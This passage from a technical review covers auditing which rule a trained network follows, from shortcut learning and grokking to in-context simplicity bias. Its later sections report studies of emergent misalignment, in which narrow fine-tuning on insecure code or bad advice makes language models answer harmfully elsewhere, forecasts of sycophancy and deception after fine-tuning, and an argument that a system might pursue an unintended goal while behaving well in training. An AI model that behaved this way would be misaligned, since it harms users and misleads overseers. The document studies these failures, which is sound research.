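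The low average and the wide spread are different problems. If a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does, every retrained copy tends to adopt it and fail in the same way, so the training data needs to change. A wide spread between copies means that the data didn't determine which rule they learned, and something arbitrary, such as the seed, did. In that case, a copy that follows the intended rule may already exist, and choosing it need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

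### Listing the candidates

People who know the subject are often the best source of candidate rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of collapsed lungs show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat them. A radiologist would probably suggest "look for the drain" as a candidate rule straight away.

Surveying experts can make this more systematic. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect that predicted survival will never rise with cancer stage if everything else stays the same. Two models trained on the same data violated this expectation in different ways. The researchers then asked clinicians which features should move the prediction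 in only one direction. Each answer can be tested by changing that feature, holding the others fixed and checking which way the prediction moves. Constraining a model to meet these expectations did not reduce its accuracy.

### Finding inputs on which they disagree

If the rules are written down, the auditor can run them on a pool of inputs and keep the inputs for which the rules give different answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used such inputs to test 270 small transformers trained to recognise correctly nested brackets. As in Wang and Murfet's experiment, counting brackets and checking the nesting gave the same answer on every training string. The 1,000 test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an incorrect order, so a model that counts brackets would accept them and a model that checks the nesting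 would reject them.

All the networks scored at least 99 per cent on ordinary strings. On the test strings, one large group mostly followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A small third group accepted any string that starts with an opening bracket, a rule that was not on the list. These networks can't have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings it should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

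An overall score would have made the third group look like a mixture of counting and nesting. The researchers found the rule by comparing the networks' answers string by string, so auditors should keep the individual answers and look for a pattern in any that fit none of the candidate rules.

When nobody can write the rules down, researchers can train a set of models that disagree. DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, gives one network several output layers, called heads. Training fits every head to the labelled data and also reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled data from the new setting. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

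Suppose two heads each answer "waterbird" for half of the unlabelled images. The mutual information between their answers is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because either way one answer determines the other. Heads that always disagree may still be using the same feature, with one reversing the other's answers. The mutual information is zero only when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so minimising it pushes the heads towards different features.

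Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. They labelled the 16 new images on which two heads disagreed most, and kept the head that did better on them. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4 per cent, against 34.8 per cent for two networks trained independently. Choosing the better of the two independent networks in the same way gave 36.0 per cent, so ordinary retraining had not produced a network that relied on the bird. Agreement between retrained copies is therefore weak evidence that the data allow only one rule.

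DivDis needs unlabelled images in which bird and background sometimes mismatch, and it does not always outperform other methods. On the standard version of CelebA, a dataset of faces, it scored 55.0 per cent on the worst group. An older method, Just Train Twice, scored 81.1 per cent when the researchers had group labels for tuning its settings, and 40.6 per cent when they did not. The heads show an auditor which rules the data allow. To find out which one an existing model follows, the auditor has to run that model on the images where the heads disagree.

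Some systems keep changing after training, so the question of which rule they follow arises again. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts some of its weights on unlabelled new inputs to make its predictions more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method on blurred images with five random seeds. The final entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. They propose adapting several copies at once, discouraging similarity between them, and combining their predictions, which raised accuracy by 1 to 4 per cent on their benchmarks. Combining copies limits the harm from a bad one but does not show which rule any of them follows.

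### The cheapest edit that separates two rules

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns the search for separating inputs into a procedure with a definite stopping point. Each image in its experiment contains three handwritten digits. The first digit selects the second if it is below 5 and the third otherwise, and the correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, low digits were close to green and high digits close to red. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based label 26 per cent of the time, because they had learned to rely on colour.

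The auditor starts with every candidate description of the network that fits the observed images, then finds the smallest edit for which two candidates predict clearly different outputs. For recolouring a digit, the size of the edit is the size of the colour change, and swapping a low digit for a high one has size 1. The auditor runs the edited image through the network, discards the candidates that predicted wrongly, and repeats until no edit below an agreed size separates any two remaining candidates. If the right description was among the candidates at the start, all the remaining ones then predict the network's output, within a small tolerance, for every edit below that size, including edits that nobody tried.

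In the nineteen-number example, how much we learn from a single query depends on which functions are possible. A query at 0 determines the function's value everywhere if the function is known to be a polynomial of degree three or less, but leaves 19^15 possibilities if it could be any function.

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks on ten images each. An audit took an average of 13.6 edits per image, with a total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random edits under the same stopping rule. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included the right description. These networks were unusually easy to describe because each had a single internal unit holding what it had read from each digit.

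### How many copies to train

If one retrained copy in ten follows a shortcut, the chance that none of ten copies follows it is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. It takes 29 copies to bring that chance below 5 per cent. For a large pretrained model, repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute and can still reveal large differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model for detecting diabetic eye disease ten times from different random starts. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on images from the four camera types used in training, but differed markedly in reliability on a fifth type.

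Depth and weight decay are worth varying as well as the seed. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one-layer networks never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule. Weight decay favoured counting in one- and three-layer networks and nesting in two-layer networks.

Even retraining with the same seed may not reproduce a result. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing the processor, or the order in which it adds up numbers, can determine whether a particular small network ever goes from memorising its data to generalising. These changes had no detectable effect on the average share of networks that generalised. An auditor should therefore report how often each rule appeared across many runs, and test the exact weights that people will use.

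### Reading the rule from the weights

Researchers have worked out the rule in a few cases by examining the network's internals. The best-known case involves grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising that DeMoss and colleagues tracked by compression. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to answer the rest correctly.

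The trained network treats addition as rotation. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. It then combines the values for a and b using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

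With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer's total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

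Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. They also found that the mechanism grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Testing the network's answers at pass 9,000 would therefore have revealed only memorisation. However, the researchers identified the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have used this measurement to forecast the jump.

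Finding a mechanism in the weights also doesn't prove that it controls the answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes simpler networks that were trained on heavily corrupted labels and got only 0.40 per cent of answers right. Idealised networks built from the wave patterns in the trained networks' weights got 95.8 per cent right.

Similar networks may also compute the same answers by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the Clock and reports a second, the Pizza, in networks whose attention was fixed instead of learned. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle and works out the sum from the direction of the midpoint. When the two points are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network's confidence depends on the difference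 between the two numbers. In one network, after the researchers isolated a single frequency, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in outputs and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They examined hundreds of networks, as well as two that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found that both kinds arrange their inputs in the same disc-shaped pattern. The dispute has little practical effect for addition, since anyone can check every pair of inputs. It is more worrying for tasks with too many inputs to check, because two teams read the same weights and described different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts a similar, earlier disagreement about networks that combine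 permutations, in which one team proposed a universal algorithm and another, using identical conditions, found a different one.

### How far such reading scales

Researchers have extended the addition result to new architectures more easily than to new tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images, but the task was still modular addition. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would require automated methods.

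In image classifiers, reliance on a shortcut may not come from any single part of the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided networks into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean data and others on data containing a shortcut. No block accounted for all of the errors. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and later layers by losing the useful one.

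Partly understanding a network's internals can still help predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked, on ordinary strings, where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such a head usually followed nesting on the test strings. But some of these networks became better at nesting when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, so the head helped predict the rule but did not cause it. Such predictions also require many similar networks whose rules are already known, which is rarely possible for a large model.

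### How an audit can go wrong

Leaving the true rule off the list is especially dangerous when all the candidates share a mistake. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks with a hidden second route for reading the first digit. All the candidates implied that changing a particular internal unit would affect the output, but in these networks the change had no effect. Because the candidates gave the same prediction for that unit, the procedure never tested it. With a cost limit of 1 and changes to that unit allowed, 97 per cent of runs ended with a false certificate.

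Twenty random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these false certificates. An auditor needs about 60 random checks (ln(20)/0.05) for a 95 per cent chance of exposing a certificate that is wrong on 5 per cent of interventions. Auditors should run some random checks even when the targeted tests all agree.

A model can also react to something unusual about the test inputs instead of applying any of the candidate rules. Under the nesting rule, all 1,000 test strings that Li and colleagues used should be rejected, so a network that rejected anything unfamiliar would also appear to follow that rule perfectly. Edited photographs carry similar risks, such as visible edges around a pasted bird. To check for this, testers can include controls that are made the same way but on which all the candidate rules agree, for example birds pasted onto matching backgrounds. If the model fails on those too,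 it may be reacting to the editing.

Finally, a model can pass every test and still behave differently on inputs just outside those tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on one kind of image corruption was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. The certificates of Khanzadeh and colleagues do not cover edits above the cost limit. An audit report therefore needs to state the range of inputs, the candidate rules and any pairs of rules the tests could not distinguish. In the nineteen-number example, after the query at 0 returns 0, the auditor can report that the function is f(x) = x if it is a polynomial of degree three or less. Without that condition, they can report only its values at 0, 4, 8 and 11.

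## Auditing language models in prompts and after fine-tuning

After pretraining, a language model can learn a new rule from examples in its prompt, which leave its weights unchanged, or from fine-tuning, which changes them. In both cases many rules fit the examples, and an auditor wants to know which one the model will follow.

### Rules inferred from a prompt

When a prompt lists ten inputs with their labels and ends with an eleventh input, a language model can often supply the right label. This ability is called in-context learning. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token training gives it a simplicity preference. During training, the model predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, and its loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities it assigned to the correct items. If the sequence is a dataset, this sum is the dataset's prequential code length. The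 weights act as the learning procedure, and the activations after the model has read some examples act as the fitted rule.

Lowering the loss therefore favours rules that are accurate and simple, in the sense of needing few examples to learn. Training on many different datasets keeps the learner from being tailored to any one of them. The argument concerns the average over the training data, so it doesn't show that the model finds the shortest code for any particular prompt.

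To test the idea, the researchers trained two transformers with the same architecture, which compressed the examples in the prompt into a short vector before answering. One learned to predict labels for new inputs. The other learned to reproduce labels for inputs already in the prompt, so its training rewarded only fit. The first predicted new labels better when the prompt had few examples, and the two did equally well when it had many. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic, the second used high powers of the input to fit the noise, while the first stayed closer to the true curve.

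GPT-4 did badly on Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden sequence (here eight digits from 1 to 6) from the scores of earlier guesses. It had a higher loss than a baseline that predicted each score from how often that score had appeared so far. A much smaller transformer trained on Mastermind did far better. Broad pretraining had evidently not given GPT-4 a short code for this task.

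### Choosing between two families

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested what a transformer does when a simple and a complex family of rules both fit the prompt. They used Markov chains, which generate each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the previous symbol in an order-1 chain and on the previous three in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose probabilities don't depend on the two older symbols.

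They trained a transformer on sequences of 300 symbols, half from random order-1 chains and half from random order-3 chains, then tested it on new chains. Its predictions matched the frequencies of pairs of symbols on order-1 sequences and of runs of four on order-3 sequences, so it used the longer history only when that helped.

Their explanation is Bayesian evidence, which favoured the fair coin in the earlier example without any explicit penalty. For a long sequence of T symbols, the evidence for order s is approximately

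log P(sequence | s) ≈ log P(sequence | best fit of order s) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T,

where V is the number of different symbols. With three symbols, order 1 has 6 free probabilities and order 3 has 54. If the true chain has order 1, the larger family fits hardly any better, and the penalty settles the matter. If the true chain has order 3, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually outweighs the penalty, which grows only as log T.

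The preference depended on the training data. A transformer trained only on order-3 chains used order-3 statistics even on order-1 sequences. With mixed training, the transformer learned to use pairs for order-1 sequences even when they made up as little as a tenth of the data. When Deora and colleagues tested a transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 on an order-2 sequence, it did not clearly use the statistics of any one order. It had learned to choose the simpler of the families it had been trained on, which is a narrower skill than finding the simplest explanation.

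They found the same preference in linear regression. Training tasks used either all 20 input features or only the first 10. When the true rule used only 10 features and the prompt contained 15 examples, both kinds of rule could fit the examples perfectly but usually predicted different values for the next input. The trained transformer's predictions were closer to the 10-feature solution.

The prompts for GPT-4 contained strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule was to copy the first bit, and the complex rule was to take the majority of three chosen bits, such as the second, fourth and fifth. With those three bits, both rules give 1 for 10011, but for 10101 copying gives 1 and the majority gives 0. When every example in the prompt fitted both rules, GPT-4 followed the copying rule on strings where the two rules give different answers. When the examples fitted only the majority rule,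 GPT-4's answers matched that rule more often.

This evidence is more limited because it comes from 50 prompts per setting and one pair of rules. With five bits, there are 5 copying rules and 10 majority rules. If each family had half the prior probability, spread evenly within it, copying the first bit would be only twice as probable as a particular majority rule. GPT-4 may have copied the first bit for another reason, such as the prominence of the first position. Comparing a majority rule with "copy the fourth bit" would help separate these explanations.

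A related preference appears in Chronos, a family of forecasting models. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) offered the models a simple and a complex continuation of the same series, and the largest model preferred the simple one more consistently than the smaller models did.

A model can also come to rely on examples in its prompt instead of learning the task. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained small language models on fixed tasks, varying the number of worked examples in each prompt, then tested them with examples that followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. On bit and string operations, models trained with more examples depended on them more, and their accuracy fell towards guessing when the examples were wrong. The paper attributes this to the rule being easier to read from the prompt than to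 learn in the weights. An auditor can use the same test to check whether a model has learned a rule or only copies it from the prompt.

### Writing the explanation out

Models appear to favor simple explanations much less when they have to state the rule themselves. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) generated logic puzzles about invented kinds of creature, so that models couldn't rely on facts about real animals. In one puzzle, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all rompuses and sarpers are dalpists. The model is told that all three are rainy and has to explain why. The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy.

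Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain every observation, and strong accuracy is the share that match the simplest explanation exactly. The parsimony score is the average number of times each hypothesis is used to derive an observation, divided by the same average for the simplest explanation. "Dalpists are rainy" is used three times, so it scores 3/3, or 1. An answer that repeats the three observations has three hypotheses, each used once, so it scores 1/3. In a check on 100 puzzles, choosing explanations by this score matched the majority of three human judges 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a rule based on the length of the answer.

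When one fact was missing and the tree of kinds had one level, every model scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy. In the harder puzzles, which had several missing facts, going from one level to two lowered accuracy from above 80 per cent to below 50 for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, a typical puzzle had 47 background statements, 20 observations and 6 or 7 missing facts. Every model explained all the observations in at least 20 per cent of these puzzles, but strong accuracy and parsimony were extremely low. The models often reversed a relation ("all mammals are cats"), added unnecessary hypotheses or repeated an observation as its own explanation.

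Sun and Saparov also tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4. Both did better than the open model Llama 3 70B at every depth. On shallow trees, the models often explained nearly everything but found the simplest explanation less often, and their strong accuracy fell faster as the trees grew. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.4 came out in 2026, so these scores may understate what current systems can do.

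The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Deora and colleagues inferred a preference from a single prediction, either in transformers trained on both families or in a choice between two short rules. In the puzzles, the model has to search a large space of explanations and write one down. An overcomplicated answer may mean that the model prefers complicated rules, or only that it failed to find the simple one. The drop in weak accuracy suggests that search is a large part of the problem, since many answers did not even explain the observations.

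The measures also differ, because evidence penalises free parameters while the puzzle score rewards hypotheses that explain many observations. A fairer comparison would ask the model for a prediction. Suppose a gergit is another kind of dalpist and no gergit appears among the observations. Then "dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, while the list of three observations implies nothing about them. A model could make the correct prediction and still write a clumsy explanation.

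### A narrow rule and a general one

Fine-tuning can produce a preference that experts don't expect. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same effect. Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict it, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026).

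Training examples of bad medical advice are consistent with at least two rules. The narrow rule is to give bad advice on medical questions and behave normally otherwise, and the general rule is to behave badly everywhere. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce something like the general rule. In the team's interim results, a model trained on 6,000 examples gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

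To obtain the narrow rule, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to questions outside medicine, so any change in behaviour there raised the loss. In the interim results, the resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions, which shows that the model could learn the narrow rule.

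The team then compared the two solutions for three sizes of update to the model. The smallest was a single vector added to the model's activations, and the largest was a low-rank adapter with many more parameters.

They first compared loss at equal norm by scaling each update up and down and measuring the loss on the medical data at every size. The general solution's lowest loss was below the narrow one's, and it typically occurred at a smaller norm.

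For the second, they mixed noise into each update x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random and at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the new update keeps the same length and only its direction changes. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.

Finally, they started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model drifted back to the general solution.

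The paper confirms that the general solution has lower loss and is more robust, and calls it more stable and more efficient. "Simpler" is an interpretation of these measurements and can only mean simpler relative to the pretrained model that the update changes.

The lower loss also means that the two rules do not fit the data equally well. In the formula for switching points, a rule that has a shorter description and fits better is preferred at every sample size, so more bad medical advice would never make the narrow rule the preferred one. The narrow rule may fit worse because it needs a filter to recognise medical questions. Suppose both rules normally give the bad answer a probability of 1/2, a loss of 1 bit, but the filter misses 2 per cent of medical questions, and on those the narrow rule gives the bad answer a probability of 1/1,000. The narrow rule's average loss is then about 1.18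 bits. However, language models recognise medical questions easily, so it isn't clear that the filter would fail even that often.

The loss comparison is weaker evidence than the reversion test, because the narrow solution was trained under an extra constraint and one would expect it to fit the medical data somewhat worse. In the reversion test, both solutions were free to change, and the model abandoned only the narrow one. Changing the data was less effective than the penalty. In the interim results, mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects still produced broad misbehaviour when one example in six was bad, and at lower shares the model learned neither rule well.

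In an interim finding, some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but scaling up their updates brought out the broad misbehaviour, which showed that they had learned the general rule and suppressed it. Auditors with access to the weights can run this test on any fine-tuned model by multiplying the update by a number above 1 and asking the same questions again.

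### Length, format and distance

These results depend on details of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the misaligned model, and further risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could make the model misaligned again, and the rapid realignment largely disappeared. They also found no consistent connection between the onset of misalignment and the sudden turn in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to it.

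Soligo and colleagues' reversion test used bad medical advice throughout, so it does not have this exact problem. Still, anyone measuring how easily a model moves between two solutions should first match answer lengths. Rao and colleagues used one base model and eight test questions, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

Finding a narrow solution without any penalty would also challenge the claim that training strongly favours the general solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried this by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also behaved better. With 200 or more test questions, the largest such advantage in behaviour was about 4 points out of 100. This result agrees with the claim, though it covers only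 one model and one training dataset.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misbehaviour is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran 822 prompts through it and measured how far each prompt's internal activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a second language model scored the answers for harmfulness. The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

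That figure probably overstates how well the method predicts individual answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so openness may explain part of the effect, but it did not explain the result for insecure code.

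They then changed the format of the training data but kept the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that "behave badly" is the simplest rule, since the content was equally bad in both formats. It suggests that the complexity of the general rule depends on how the data lead the model to represent it.

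The experiments also cast doubt on whether there is only one general rule. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. In the model Olmo, Li and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised that model's rate to 15.3 per cent.

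A third rule may describe these models better than the narrow or the general one: the more a question resembles the training questions, the worse the model behaves. An audit that tested only medical questions and a few distant ones could miss this pattern, so the auditor should include prompts at several distances and in more than one format. Distance was, however, a poor guide to the effect of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a prompt changed harmfulness a great deal, but the correlation between harmfulness and distance was only between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the activations predicted these changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it required scores from the misaligned model.

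### Forecasts made before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction more directly. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy or deception. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The researchers held out some of the datasets and the five most capable models for the final test.

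Each forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case with an increase than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the training data and estimated the probability of an increase scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

The best method scored 0.80. It uses a language model to rate how coherently the dataset pushes towards the behaviour in question and how broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that behaviour has emerged in other training runs and how often the target model already shows it, giving most weight to the breadth rating. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the method was right 69.7 per cent of the time.

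These are real forecasts, but only of misbehaviour on multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. When the researchers used the ratings to remove suspect examples from an ordinary training set, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

The forecasting method also uses no measure of simplicity. Nobody has shown that its ratings correlate with the norm or stability of the resulting update, though one could read "coherently" as an informal judgement that a single short description, such as "flatters the user", covers the data.

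Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was simpler only after training both the narrow and general solutions, when they already knew which one ordinary training produces. Zhang and colleagues could explain 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores between questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning, but they too had to fit their model to scores measured afterwards. To use these measurements for prediction, someone could train narrow and general solutions for a new dataset on a small model, compare their loss at equal norm, and state in advance which one a larger model will learn. The format experiments would be a good test, since the measured advantage of the general solution should shrink when the same advice appears as code.

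### From simple rules to simple goals

Some writers on AI safety extend this reasoning from rules to goals. They argue that if training favours short descriptions, a capable system is more likely to acquire a goal that takes few bits to specify than the one its designers intended, which has many exceptions. The system could still behave well throughout training, because good behaviour there would serve many different goals. The reply is that this argument doesn't specify a measure of simplicity. "Be helpful" is short in English but very long in a language with no words for people or their wishes, and how simple a goal is for a network depends on what the network learned to represent in pretraining. The bad-advice experiments at least have a definite measure, the norm of an update to a particular model, and two trained solutions to compare. Showing that one goal is more probable than another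 would require a similar measure for goals and a way to tell which goal a trained system has.
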